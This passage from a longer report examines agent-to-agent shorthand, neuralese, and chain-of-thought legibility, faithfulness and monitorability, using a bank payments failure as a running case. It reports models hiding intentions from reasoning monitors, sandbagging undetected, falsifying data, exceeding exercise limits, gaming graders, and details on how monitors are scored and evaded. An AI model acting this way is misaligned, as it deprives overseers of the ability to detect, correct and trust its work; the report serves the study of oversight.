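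The agents with the shortest memory used an ambiguous code, in which three quarters of the objects shared their usual message with at least one other object. The receiver could still interpret the messages because it saw the four candidates and could rule some out. An investigator who had kept every message but not the candidates could not have told which object many of the messages referred to. To interpret the bank's records, the engineer may likewise need the files the agents had open as well as their messages.

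A code can spread through a large group even if nobody is in charge. *Lexical Consensus* (2026) traces this idea to the language games of Luc Steels in the 1990s and to a 2006 model by Baronchelli and others. In the simplest version, agents meet in pairs and one of them names an object. If the listener knows the word, both forget every other word they had for that object. If not, the listener adds it to its list. After enough meetings, one word is left, although no agent ever saw the whole group. Language models reached a similar result in *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (2026), where five agents named five unfamiliar images over 200 rounds and ended with a single shared word for each.

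Agents can also copy what they see. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) examines 1,201 usernames that agents chose on a wiki, such as OpenAIResearchHelperMay08. Nobody had told the agents what to call themselves, yet only 6% of the pieces in these names were new. If 20% of the last 30 names contained "Scout", about 20% of newcomers used it too. Older names had much less influence, so the popular pieces changed over time.

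### What Emergence reported

In September 2026 Emergence, an AI company in New York, told a newspaper that agents in its simulated town, Emergence World, had developed vocabularies of their own. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform and an earlier 15-day run. Agents move between more than 40 places, use more than 120 tools, propose rules and vote on them. Each has three kinds of lasting memory: a record of events, a diary and notes on its relationships with other agents. These are good conditions for conventions to form, since the same agents meet repeatedly and can remember what they said.

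The language findings come from a later, larger run, which put 80 agents in eight worlds for 16 days, according to the SmarterArticles blog post *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026). Seven worlds each used a single model, and the eighth mixed them. The agents also had a central bank and a reputation system, which gave them plenty of reason to talk about trust.

In the first days, human reviewers reportedly could not follow about 55% of the messages from Google's Gemini agents, 50% from OpenAI's, more than 40% from Claude agents and 20% from DeepSeek's. Messages from Qwen and Mistral agents remained mostly readable. Tony Thorne, who directs an archive of slang at King's College London, read some of the transcripts and compared them to *Finnegans Wake*.

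It is unclear who the reviewers were, how many there were, or what counted as failing to follow a message. The percentages could be very different if reviewers counted a message as unreadable whenever they could not define one word, rather than only when the whole message made no sense. There is also no human comparison. An outsider would also fail to follow some messages between nurses on a hospital ward or traders at a bank. Since each model had only one world to itself, a habit that a single agent started could account for some of the difference between models.

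A few days also seems a short time for ten agents to agree on enough new meanings to make half their messages unreadable. Some of the difficulty may instead have come from the compressed style that Clark and colleagues measured, which appears even in conversations of a dozen turns. But the run involved more than 850,000 model calls, or about 660 per agent per day, so each agent did a lot even in a few days. Independent researchers could separate the two explanations by checking whether the unreadable words had meant something else on the first day.

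They would need the transcripts to do that. Emergence has published the agents' profiles, the rules of the worlds, the configuration files and interactive replays. As of late September, it had announced but not released the full record of tool calls that the language claims are based on. Until outsiders can read that record, they cannot check the percentages Emergence reported from its own experiment.

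The coinages are easier to assess because their meanings are fairly clear. OpenAI agents used "clean null" for a check that established that something was absent, rather than one that merely found nothing. Agents in the mixed world used "cold read" 1,472 times for a review by someone with no stake in the result. Claude agents used "name-first" for taking responsibility for a claim by putting one's own name to it. DeepSeek agents called an agent that built tools for others a "forge-smith".

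Several of these terms are about checking work and answering for it, so the agents had developed a vocabulary for accountability that the people they might have to answer to could not easily understand.

Satya Nitta, Emergence's executive chair, said that observability is not the same as understandability. Emergence World logs every action, message, vote and change to an agent's memory, so its operators could see all of it without knowing what much of it meant. The bank in the payments case, which kept every message, had the same problem.

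### Five characters for a paragraph

Simulated towns are too complicated to show exactly what makes agents change their language. Elias Stengel-Eskin and Simon Kirby lead GlossoGen, a more controlled platform funded by the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) explains that researchers choose the task and the agents' tools, and can repeat the experiment. By default, the agents cannot run code or access anything outside the platform.

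In one GlossoGen task, a cube-shaped alien called a Veyru has fallen ill on Earth. A stranger is with the patient but knows nothing about its anatomy. An expert doctor knows what to do but can only learn the symptoms from the stranger. The Veyru gets worse if they take too long to communicate, so they have a reason to shorten anything they have to say more than once. Agents also developed a language of their own under pressure in another GlossoGen task, a game of finding the differences between two scenes.

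One instruction in a GlossoGen experiment reportedly shrank from 151 characters to five. To see what this implies, take a set of 64 characters, made up of the 26 capital letters, the 26 small letters, ten digits and two punctuation marks. The number of different five-character messages is

$$64^5 = 2^{30} = 1{,}073{,}741{,}824.$$

Five characters are enough to label about a billion different instructions, far more than any doctor would need. But a choice among $2^{30}$ possibilities carries only 30 bits of information. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that ordinary English carries roughly one bit per character, which would give the original instruction about 150 bits. The short message cannot hold all of that. It works like a library shelf mark, which identifies a book but contains none of its text.

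The rest of the meaning is in what the two agents remember. If the doctor sends "q7R-b", nobody can work out the treatment from those five characters alone. Somebody who has the earlier rounds can look for the last time the doctor gave the instruction in full and trace how it got shorter. An organisation that wants to be able to explain its agents' work therefore has to keep old messages for as long as agents use the words introduced in them. A deployer that keeps logs for only the six months that the EU's AI Act requires could lose the only definition of a word its agents still use.

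An outsider also has less to learn if the code has a structure. If the first character always stands for a part of the body, the second for a tool and so on, a reader needs at most 5 × 64 = 320 entries to understand every possible message. If each message is an arbitrary label, the reader needs an entry for every message the agents use. In the signalling game with 27 messages, Talebirad and colleagues found little consistent structure, though in some runs with more possible messages the sender put colour and shape in separate positions. They also cite earlier work in which codes became more structured as one generation of agents taught them to the next. A team whose members change often might therefore develop shorthand that is easier for people to learn too.

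### The Facebook bots

Facebook researchers trained chatbots to negotiate over how to divide a set of objects. When two bots learned from each other, their English degenerated, with phrases such as "to me" repeated over and over. The training rewarded good deals and gave the bots no reason to write grammatical sentences. Reports of secret AI languages often bring up a 2017 story about this experiment, in which Facebook supposedly shut down the two bots in alarm because they had invented a language that humans could not understand.

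The researchers wanted bots that could negotiate with people, so they changed the training. As Baronchelli explains, they kept one of the two bots fixed as a model of human dialogue, which forced the other to stay close to English. Nobody shut the bots down in a panic. Dhruv Batra, then at Facebook's AI laboratory, spent considerable effort correcting the story, according to SmarterArticles.

In the true version, the Facebook bots drifted away from English because clear English was not part of the goal, much as the small model in Clark and colleagues' experiment dropped "that". The case also shows that developers can prevent such drift fairly easily if they notice it and want to. But the bots were useless to their makers once people could not understand them, whereas a company may be happy with coding agents that write to one another in gibberish if the code works.

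### Is it just jargon?

Headlines have not changed much since 2017. In 2026, Euronews reported the Emergence findings under the headline *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says*. Some serious commentators are also worried. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in his newsletter that communication methods agents develop themselves are a new source of risk, because they could make it easier for AI systems to develop misaligned goals. Schmidt Sciences points out that people often rely on agents' messages to detect cheating or collusion and to find out how a team of agents reached its answer. It adds that a person can take over from an agent only if they can understand the messages it has exchanged with other agents.

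SmarterArticles is less alarmed and argues that the agents were using dense jargon whose parts anyone can learn, and were not hiding anything. For example, one of Emergence's Claude agents described a document as "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". "Cold hands" evidently refers to cold reads, and the agent meant that the paper had been through three independent reviews and had improved each time.

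An agent that joins the team learns the shorthand from examples, without a secret key, and a person can study the same examples. In Humphreys's terms, the messages are opaque to a reader who has just opened the transcript, but not essentially opaque. Shorthand is therefore weak evidence that there are tasks no human can follow, much weaker than neuralese would be.

Professional jargon has a safeguard that agents' shorthand lacks. A surgeon's independent peers know her obscure terms, but the vocabulary of ten agents in a simulated town may be understood only by those agents, whose conduct is in question. Many terms also disappear quickly. Baronchelli and his colleagues tracked newly coined names through 2.56 million messages from Moltbook and from simulated worlds. Most never spread beyond the place where they began. Of the names that became popular in Moltbook's first two weeks, only about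 half appeared again in April or later.

The alarmed reading of what the Emergence agents were doing seems wrong, at least judging by the public examples, but its practical concern is still valid. Somebody could learn the shorthand, but in most organisations nobody has that job, and the need for it may become apparent only after a failure, when somebody has to learn it from scratch. Misconduct could go unnoticed in messages that nobody reads, even if the agents did not intend any secrecy.

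### Ordinary words with new meanings

Readers who see a strange phrase like "cold hands" can at least tell that they are missing something. Baronchelli thinks a related problem arises when agents give new meanings to plain English words, because a reader may recognize every word of a message and still misunderstand it.

His team demonstrated this in an experiment with Alibaba's Qwen models. Groups of ten agents played a guessing game with six objects that had no distinguishing features, and the agents began calling them names like "red" and "green", although they had no information about colour. In 20 further groups, agents in the same group used the same word for an object 63% of the time by the end. Agents in different groups did so 16% of the time, even after the researchers had matched up the objects to make agreement as high as possible. Within each group, "red" had acquired a definite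 meaning unrelated to its dictionary meaning.

"Clean null" went through a similar change in one of the simulated towns. Agents there first used the phrase for a claim they had tested properly without finding an effect. One agent then made CLEAN_NULL a result code in a tool for grading claims. After that, the phrase's meaning depended on what the tool counted as a proper test. An auditor who saw the code in a report might reasonably assume that someone had tested the claim rigorously, but that assumption could be wrong.

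Suppose the agents at the bank had started to write "verified" when code passed tests written by their own team. The engineer reads "interest rules verified" and assumes somebody has compared the rules with the customers' contracts. She has no reason to look the word up. An invented term such as "VRF-2" would have been harder to read but might have served her better, because she would have had to ask what it meant.

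The share of messages that reviewers cannot follow is an incomplete measure of the problem. Emergence's Mistral agents wrote mostly readable messages, but they used the phrase "the ledger remembers" more than 5,000 times to warn that others would check an agent's record of past actions and that its reputation would suffer. A reviewer could understand the words and still miss that they were a warning. A better test would be to have reviewers predict what the agents did next and compare their predictions with the log.

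Baronchelli recommends reading agents' words alongside their actions. This is easiest when a word has become part of a program. For example, a programmer can read the exact definition of CLEAN_NULL in the grading tool's code. When agents use a word only in conversation, an investigator has to collect many examples and see what each one led to.

### Glossaries

The obvious remedy is to make agents write down what their terms mean. They can do this and still be brief. In *When LLMs Develop Languages*, Pei, Huang and Wang (2026) had models invent compact notations for solving problems. Each notation came with a written card that listed its symbols and their purposes, its grammar and the rules for using it. The researchers kept the notations that gave correct answers in the fewest tokens and had the models improve on them. The best ones needed between a sixth and a third as many generated tokens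 as ordinary step-by-step reasoning, with about the same accuracy. The model also has to read the card, which takes some extra computation. The researchers did not select for how well people could understand the cards, but such a card would still give an auditor a much better starting point than nothing.

A glossary may even help the agents. In the signalling game, the agents that had the public table, a kind of glossary, did best. Some agents instead kept a private list of ten entries that they could edit after each round. Outdated and contradictory entries built up, and by the end these agents were right only 53% of the time, worse than agents without a list. A useful glossary therefore needs a person or software to remove errors and to record when each meaning came into use, because an investigator who looks up a word from the first week of a project needs the meaning it had then.

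Agents' own definitions also need checking, because an agent can wrongly describe how it uses a term. An auditor could take a sample of messages, use the glossary to predict what the agents would do after each one, and check how often the predictions were right. For a more demanding test, based on Schmidt Sciences' point about people taking over from agents, the bank could give an engineer the glossary and the recent messages and ask her to do one agent's job for an hour. If she could not, the glossary would be inadequate.

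### Plain-language rules

Companies could instead require agents to write so that outsiders can understand them. Facebook's researchers did something similar when they kept one bot's language close to human dialogue. Results from recent models suggest that developers can also improve writing style. Clark and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 used fewer difficult features than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons, and the difference was clear in eight.

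Plain language makes messages longer, which adds expense and delay. If the savings Pei and colleagues measured carried over to messages between agents, plain English might take three to six times as many tokens as a compact notation. A bank can probably afford that for a project of this importance. A company using thousands of agents to race its competitors would find it harder to justify, especially if its customers never ask to see the messages.

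A rule against coinages might also make private shorthand harder to notice. Agents that may not write "VRF-2" could give "verified" the same private meaning. A plain-language rule therefore works best with a short list of words that the organisation defines in advance, such as "tested", "verified" and "approved". Aviation does this for radio calls between pilots and controllers, and banks already do it in their contracts.

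### Translation by another model

Even plain messages may be too numerous for people to read. At ten seconds each, the 2.56 million messages that Baronchelli's team studied would take one person about 7,100 hours, or roughly four working years. Machines will have to do some of the reading, and a model that translates shorthand into plain English could work through a large transcript quickly.

The danger is that a translation can be fluent but wrong. A translator that receives one message at a time will tend to give each word its usual meaning, so it would treat "red" as a colour and "verified" as a reassurance, even if the agents had agreed on other meanings. Clark and colleagues used software to translate models' sentences into Japanese and back, which made most of the difficult features less common. This is useful for style, but the software handled each sentence separately and had no access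 to what a group of agents had agreed earlier. A translator, like a human reader, needs the history of the conversation to interpret those terms.

Models with access to a great deal of history still make mistakes. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) summarises an investigation of the Hugging Face incident, in which investigators used AI models to help analyse the agents' records. These models repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and were too confident. Omissions are especially serious in an inquiry, because the person relying on the translation does not know what is missing.

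Courts that rely on an interpreter can ask another one to check a disputed passage, and a witness's lawyer may speak the language. Similarly, a bank whose AI agents write to each other in a private shorthand could have models from two companies translate the messages and send every disagreement to a person. This would miss errors that both models made. The bank should also keep the original messages and require each translation to cite the earlier examples that support it, so that an engineer can check them herself.

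Translation used this way could make the payments case manageable. Once the engineer knows which lines of code are wrong, a model can find the messages that mention them and the first use of each unfamiliar term. She might then have to read a few dozen messages and learn perhaps ten words, and she could explain both to the regulator. She would know what the agents had told one another about the faulty code. It is harder to establish whether they had shared their real reasons for writing it, because a model can give a clear explanation that doesn't match what produced its output.

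## When a model's written reasoning stops being a usable record

To find out why an agent wrote the faulty lines, the engineer at the bank would want to read its chain of thought, the text it wrote while working out what to do, as well as its messages to other agents. The chain of thought ought to be better evidence than the messages of why the agent acted, because the agent wrote it to solve a problem rather than to inform a reader.

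A model's written reasoning may be unusable to someone reviewing its code for three reasons. It may be illegible, meaning the reviewer cannot understand it. It may be unfaithful, meaning it gives reasons other than those that produced the code. Or it may be missing, because the model reached its answer without writing anything down. A glossary might help with illegible reasoning, but not with unfaithful or missing reasoning.

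### Why developers read the chain of thought

A language model calculates each token by passing numbers through a fixed series of perhaps a hundred layers. If a problem takes more successive steps than one pass allows, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back, much as most people need paper to multiply two four-digit numbers. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (2025), Tomek Korbak, a researcher at OpenAI, gave this as one of two reasons why people can monitor models' reasoning. The other was that models struggled to keep information out of their reasoning, even when told to.

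Developers soon began monitoring this written reasoning. In March 2025, OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* described how a second model, reading the first one's chain of thought, had caught it subverting tests, deceiving users and giving up on hard problems. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, found that monitoring the reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. The monitor could even be weaker than the model it was watching, which is encouraging for anyone who has to oversee work beyond their own ability.

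When the researchers penalised models for writing down bad intentions, the models hid their intentions and most of the misbehaviour continued. A model can avoid a penalty on its text by making any change that improves how the text looks, and leaving something out is easier than behaving well.

OpenAI therefore tries not to grade the reasoning at all. As its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explains in *An Alien Mind* (2026), a developer that rewards only the results gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything in its chain of thought. OpenAI also hid the chain of thought from users of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, mainly to protect it from pressure of this kind. (A lesser reason was to stop competitors from training their own models on it.)

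The bank stored every message, but its supplier may have given it only summaries of the agents' reasoning, and perhaps few of those. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that up to 80% of the summaries were missing when the UK's AI Security Institute tested the model on long simulated cybersecurity tasks. Showing customers the full text would help them explain failures, but their complaints about odd or embarrassing passages would give developers a reason to train the model to tidy up its reasoning. A sensible compromise would be for the supplier to keep the full text and release it to an investigator after a serious failure.

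In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and several other organisations described monitoring a model's written reasoning as a "new and fragile opportunity" in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). They accepted that it would miss some misbehaviour, as every other known oversight method does, but thought it promising enough to deserve more research. Developments since then have supported their description of it as fragile.

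### Skulls in a card game

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model released in June, gives an example of illegible reasoning. In a few training environments, the model began to use invented jargon, odd punctuation and emojis when it worked on a task for a long time. It typically returned to more normal language shortly before it called a tool or replied to a person, so anyone who read only the replies would have seen little sign of the change.

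The most extreme case was a card puzzle, apparently a variant of the solitaire game FreeCell, in which the player can park a few cards in spare cells. Near the end of training, the model's reasoning started in ordinary language but gradually became incomprehensible in most of the longer attempts. One passage contains line after line of card symbols, arrows and hyphens run together, with rows of skulls after some moves, swearing in German and the label "THE-NEW-CANCER" for the jack of diamonds. Someone who knows the game can work out part of this. Marking a card "→cell" must mean parking it, and the skulls seem to mark lines of play that fail. The passage resembles the shorthand that agents use with one another, but the model was writing only for itself.

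Anthropic found these passages by sampling several hundred thousand transcripts from across the model's training. Software using two older Claude models summarised the transcripts in stages and rated every summary for surprising or worrying behaviour. Several researchers then read summaries and related transcripts at many points during training. They found little sign of deception and no clear evidence that the model was pursuing a goal of its own. These findings are reassuring about the model's actions, because those were on record, but less so about the illegible passages, which the older models may have understood no better than people did.

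Anthropic describes Mythos 5's reasoning as somewhat denser than that of earlier models, with only rare passages that are almost completely illegible. On maths and physics problems with a few known solutions, a judge model could identify the solution method from Mythos 5's reasoning about as often as from that of other Claude models.

*The unintelligibility is ours* explains similar text from OpenAI's older o3 model as drift. Nothing rewarded o3 for writing like a person, so its style slowly came to resemble the private notes people type on their phones. On this view, the habit should fade if it is less efficient than plain English, because companies and training methods both favour efficiency. That may be right in general, but Anthropic's model was still filling its work on card puzzles with skulls near the end of training.

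Since June, the AI Security Institute has reported that it could generally understand Astra's reasoning, but that the reasoning was more compressed than that of OpenAI's earlier models and contained more phrases with no clear meaning. The institute also had preliminary evidence that the reasoning became less legible later in a long task, where an investigator would most need to understand it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the new model is among the best the company has tested at controlling the contents of its own reasoning. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

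When a model's reasoning about a card game is illegible, a researcher can replay the moves and work out what most of the symbols meant. An agent's reasoning about a settlement rule would be harder to decode, because the engineer could compare it only with the code and the contracts.

### Reasons that did not produce the answer

A model's written reasoning can be clear and still leave out what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested for this by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. If a model switched to A when given the hint, the hint had probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought would have mentioned that. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.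 The unfaithful explanations were longer on average than the faithful ones.

Those models are long out of date, but the problem has not gone away. In one of OpenAI's tests, adding a patient's opinion to a health question shifted Astra's answers, yet its chain of thought gave what looked like an independent medical argument. Longer reasoning did not solve this. Astra's final replies cited the opinion more often than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but its chain of thought had not become more transparent about the influence.

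The researchers could detect the influence only because they asked many questions with and without the opinion and compared the answers. An investigator usually has only one case. If a doctor's AI system recommended surgery and its reasoning cited only the scan, a tribunal could not tell from the text whether the patient's opinion had changed the recommendation.

Anthropic found further cases in Mythos 5 by examining the model's internal activity. The model sometimes stopped a task early without mentioning why, while its internal activity suggested the reason was fatigue or a shortage of tokens. It also sometimes considered how a grader would mark its work, but almost never wrote this down. These findings are only as reliable as the methods for reading a model's internal activity. If they are right, a reader of the chain of thought would have missed that thinking about the grader affected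 how the model behaved, for instance by leading it to stress how carefully it was following instructions.

People's sincere explanations can also be incomplete, but a tribunal has other ways to test what a surgeon tells it. If the tribunal questioned the model again, the new answer would be more text with the same weakness.

### Answers without written reasoning

A model does not have to write down what it can work out in a single pass through its layers, and the range of problems it can solve this way is growing. The AI Security Institute tested models on competition maths problems without letting them reason in writing. Sol could solve half of the problems that take a person about 3.6 minutes, while Astra could solve half of those that take 30.9 minutes. The institute warned that Astra's training data might have included some of the problems, which would inflate its score.

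This weakens the first of Korbak's two reasons for optimism, that hard problems force a model to reason in writing. It does not mean that an agent could write half an hour's worth of code without written reasoning, because maths problems are not software. But the faulty lines in the payments software could have been easy enough for the agent to produce without any. The engineer could then have a complete transcript that shows when the agent wrote the lines but not why.

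Developers can also build models that do more of their reasoning internally. In an ordinary model, the final layer produces a long list of numbers, which software uses to pick one token. The model keeps some internal results from earlier tokens, but it can start a new round of calculation only from the token just picked. In 2024, researchers at Meta showed with a system called Coconut that a model could reason by skipping the token and taking the whole list of numbers as its next input. Another design, called recurrent depth, sends the numbers through some of the same layers several times before the software picks a token. If a model with 100 layers repeats 40 of them four more times, each token gets 260 steps of calculation instead of 100. Both designs let the model take more steps before it writes anything a person can read.

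This is neuralese inside a single model. It appeals to developers partly because words are a narrow channel. If a model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, the token can carry at most

$$\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6 \text{ bits}.$$

A list of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, can hold 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. A model will not use all that capacity well, but it can keep several half-formed possibilities at once instead of choosing one, as it would have to when writing a sentence.

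*What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands* (Scribner, 2026), an Axios article, cites a July study in which experimental agents that communicated without words finished tasks four times faster than agents that used text. They also generated between 70.8% and 83.7% fewer tokens and were up to 14.6% more accurate. However, the written notations in Pei and colleagues' experiment saved a similar share of tokens. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tasks, but developers may be able to get much of the saving and still keep a written record.

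### How OpenAI measures monitorability

Monitorability is how well an observer can predict facts about a model's behaviour from what it writes and does. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced a set of tests for it. One model does a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The researchers already know the right answer, so they can score the monitor.

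Researchers may change one thing about a task, such as by adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the model's answer. They may set a maths problem that can be solved only with certain theorems and ask which steps the model took. Or they may ask about a property of the result, such as whether the model's code cheats on its tests.

The score is the share of cheating that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of honest work that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything catches all the cheating but scores zero, because it clears none of the honest work.

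OpenAI ran these tests with monitors that saw only the chain of thought, only the actions and final outputs, or everything. Astra was less monitorable than Sol at most lengths when the monitor read only the reasoning, and also when it saw everything. Most of the drop in the reasoning-only score came from Astra's shorter chains of thought, which often left out the evidence the monitor needed and were more often empty or nearly empty. When both models wrote at length, most of the gap closed. A bank could therefore get a better record by paying for more reasoning, but this would not help in cases like the patient's opinion, where the reasoning was misleading at any length.

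Astra was easier to monitor than Sol when the monitor saw only actions and outputs. This was partly a real improvement, because Astra disclosed more in its final answers about what had influenced them. But in one test, both models tried to hide a leak of confidential figures, and Astra scored better only because it was worse at hiding it.

### Control over the record

Korbak's second reason for optimism was that models struggled to control what they wrote in their reasoning. OpenAI measures this control by pairing an ordinary question with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid a certain word. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so OpenAI compares models at similar lengths. For chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%.

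In one example, researchers asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the models not to think about the question in their reasoning. The two older models discussed the instruction and then wrote a name anyway. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk with a ceramic mug near the window and still answered correctly.

The AI Security Institute's version of the test gave higher figures, 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol. The results depend heavily on how researchers word the request, so comparisons between models are more informative than any single figure. Anthropic's models have the same problem as OpenAI's. In the institute's tests, Mythos Preview followed such instructions 78% of the time, compared with 64% for the later Mythos 5 and 30% for Claude Opus 4.8.

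The cause is uncertain. Astra's control increased during trial-and-error training, which had not happened with earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not directly grade the reasoning to any significant extent, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture were not responsible. Some observers had suspected the architecture because Astra reportedly makes some use of recurrent depth. Anthropic accidentally graded some of Mythos 5's reasoning because of technical errors in a small fraction of training episodes. After several tests, it concluded that Mythos 5 was probably harder to monitor than recent Opus models but about as easy as Mythos Preview, or slightly easier. The AI Security Institute, however, expected Mythos 5 to be harder to monitor than Anthropic's other models.

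Courts often trust routine business records because the clerks who made them had no lawsuit in mind. A model's chain of thought deserved similar trust while models could do little to shape it. Once they can, an investigator cannot tell which passages a model has shaped, so the record deserves less trust even if models seldom do this.

A model's ability to control its reasoning is not evidence that it will use that ability to hide something, and in most of these tests the researchers had told the model what to do. One OpenAI result is harder to dismiss because nobody had asked the model, Astra, to avoid detection. The researchers instructed Astra to attack a planted target, and a monitor that read only its reasoning caught every successful attack. When they also told Astra that such a monitor was watching, the monitor caught substantially fewer. A monitor that also had access to Astra's actions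 still caught them all.

Actions reveal much less when the misconduct is doing a job badly. In a test of dangerous knowledge, OpenAI told both models to give wrong answers on purpose and to avoid detection. A monitor reading the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring system, which also saw the answers, caught almost none from either model. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. A deliberate error can look the same as an honest one from outside, so a forum must have some evidence of the model's reasons to tell them apart.

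More encouragingly, OpenAI asked Astra to solve difficult maths problems secretly while doing a programming job. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor looking for unrelated maths always detected it. OpenAI infers that Astra cannot conceal complex reasoning that it needs to write down. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critical commentary, calls OpenAI's claims on this point unjustified. The test favours the monitor, because it is hard to do much maths without writing something recognisable. The result is weaker evidence about misconduct that takes little thought.

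### Better behaviour, weaker evidence

OpenAI released Astra despite these results because it judged that the model behaved better than Sol. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to agents, had each model redo the last turn in a simulated workspace, and used a monitor to look for misconduct. The monitor flagged 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for Sol. Serious cases are actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. The monitor raised milder flags on 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for Sol, although Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often. Astra also resisted 99.79% of attacks that hide malicious instructions in material an agent reads, compared with 96.23% for Sol.

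Fewer flags could mean less misconduct or a monitor that misses more of it. OpenAI's regular monitor reads the chain of thought as well as the actions, and Astra's chain of thought is less informative. If the two models had behaved equally badly, the monitor would have to be less than half as likely to catch Astra's misconduct for the flags to fall this much. That seems unlikely for misconduct such as deleting data, which is visible in the agent's actions. For subtler faults, such as hiding doubts about a result, it is more plausible that part of the apparent improvement comes from the monitor missing more cases.

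In 9.6% of the simulated tasks, Astra also wrote that it might be in a test, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had shown such suspicions, serious flags still dropped by about 57%, so the suspicions do not seem to explain the improvement. But this check relies on the models writing their suspicions down.

Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, was also cautious. It found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But it did not consider low rates of misbehaviour in its tests substantial evidence either way, because it had only three days and Astra often wrote that it might be in a test. The critical commentary suggests that some of Astra's better behaviour may even be a warning sign. This is hard to settle from outside, because a model that had only learned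 to do well in tests would produce many of the same results as one whose behaviour had really improved.

Astra's reasoning is still worth reading. In simulated cybersecurity exercises run by the AI Security Institute, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, but in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. In a group of runs chosen because such attacks were more likely, Astra always considered in its chain of thought what the exercise allowed, and it often went ahead anyway. Without that text, investigators might have concluded that Astra had never considered the limits. They would probably have recommended clearer instructions, which did help, and missed that Astra sometimes considered a limit and then overstepped it.

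### What to do about a fading record

Pachocki's company has relied on this kind of monitoring more than on any other way of checking its models' alignment, but he writes that its usefulness is "progressively diminishing". He attributes this to more unwritten reasoning, models' growing control over what they write, and a problem that especially affects agents. An agent's reasoning increasingly blends with its messages to people, tool use and exchanges with other AI systems. Developers have to train many of those interactions directly, which makes it hard to avoid training the reasoning too.

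He hopes that research can reverse some of the decline, for instance by combining written reasoning with monitors that read a model's internal activity. He also expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress, and thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) likewise concludes that developers need ways to audit a model besides reading its chain of thought. The company says it will not accept a further loss of monitorability beyond a certain limit without new evidence that its models' good behaviour carries over to new situations. Outsiders will be able to judge that promise more easily once they know the limit.

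Microsoft's draft code of conduct for AI prohibits its models from using neuralese to reason or to communicate with other AI systems, Scribner reported in December 2026. The company's president, Brad Smith, warned that developers were building models that do more of their reasoning internally and that agents were starting to talk to one another in neuralese. Scribner notes that researchers have seen neuralese in controlled experiments, but that Smith did not say which agents were using it or how widely. His warning therefore gives more reason to prevent neuralese than to believe it has already spread.

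A ban on neuralese would be easiest to adopt now, before many products depend on it. If the efficiency gains seen in experiments carried over to products, companies that obeyed the ban would be at a disadvantage, so it would probably work better as a rule for the whole industry. It would also solve only part of the problem, because ordinary models are getting better at working without written reasoning. The AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 could often complete both its assigned task and a harmful side task without writing out its reasoning.

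Microsoft's rule also needs a boundary, because every language model does some of its reasoning in numbers between tokens. One way to draw it, based on the institute's maths test, is for a regulator to limit the length of the tasks a model is able to complete without writing anything down, measured by how long they would take a human. The limit would apply both to models that loop internally and to models that do more in a single pass. A bank could put the same limit in its contract with the company that supplies its agents.

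## Interpretability: what explanations from inside a model can supply

A chain of thought may be missing or misleading, but the company that supplies a model can usually repeat the calculations that produced its output. In the payments case, the supplier would need the same version of the model and the full text the agent was working from. It could then feed that text back in and record every number the model computes, called activations, until the agent wrote the faulty lines. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from these activations.

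Regulators could not use the raw numbers inside a model. Someone would have to turn them into an explanation, which might be wrong or leave out the part that mattered.

### What a forum needs

Suppose the supplier tells the regulator that the agent misread the contract clause about customers who join mid-month. The regulator should ask whether that happened in this particular decision, because the agent may have read the clause correctly even if models of this kind often misread contracts.

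The explanation also has to be complete enough to rule out other causes of the fault. The faulty code would look the same whether the agent misread the clause or understood it and used a simpler calculation because that passed the tests. A clearer specification would prevent only the misreading.

The regulator has to be able to understand the explanation, which rules out a diagram with 10,000 nodes. Someone who doubts the explanation should also be able to run a test that might prove it wrong, much as an opposing expert can re-examine a blood sample.

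### Explanations from outside the model

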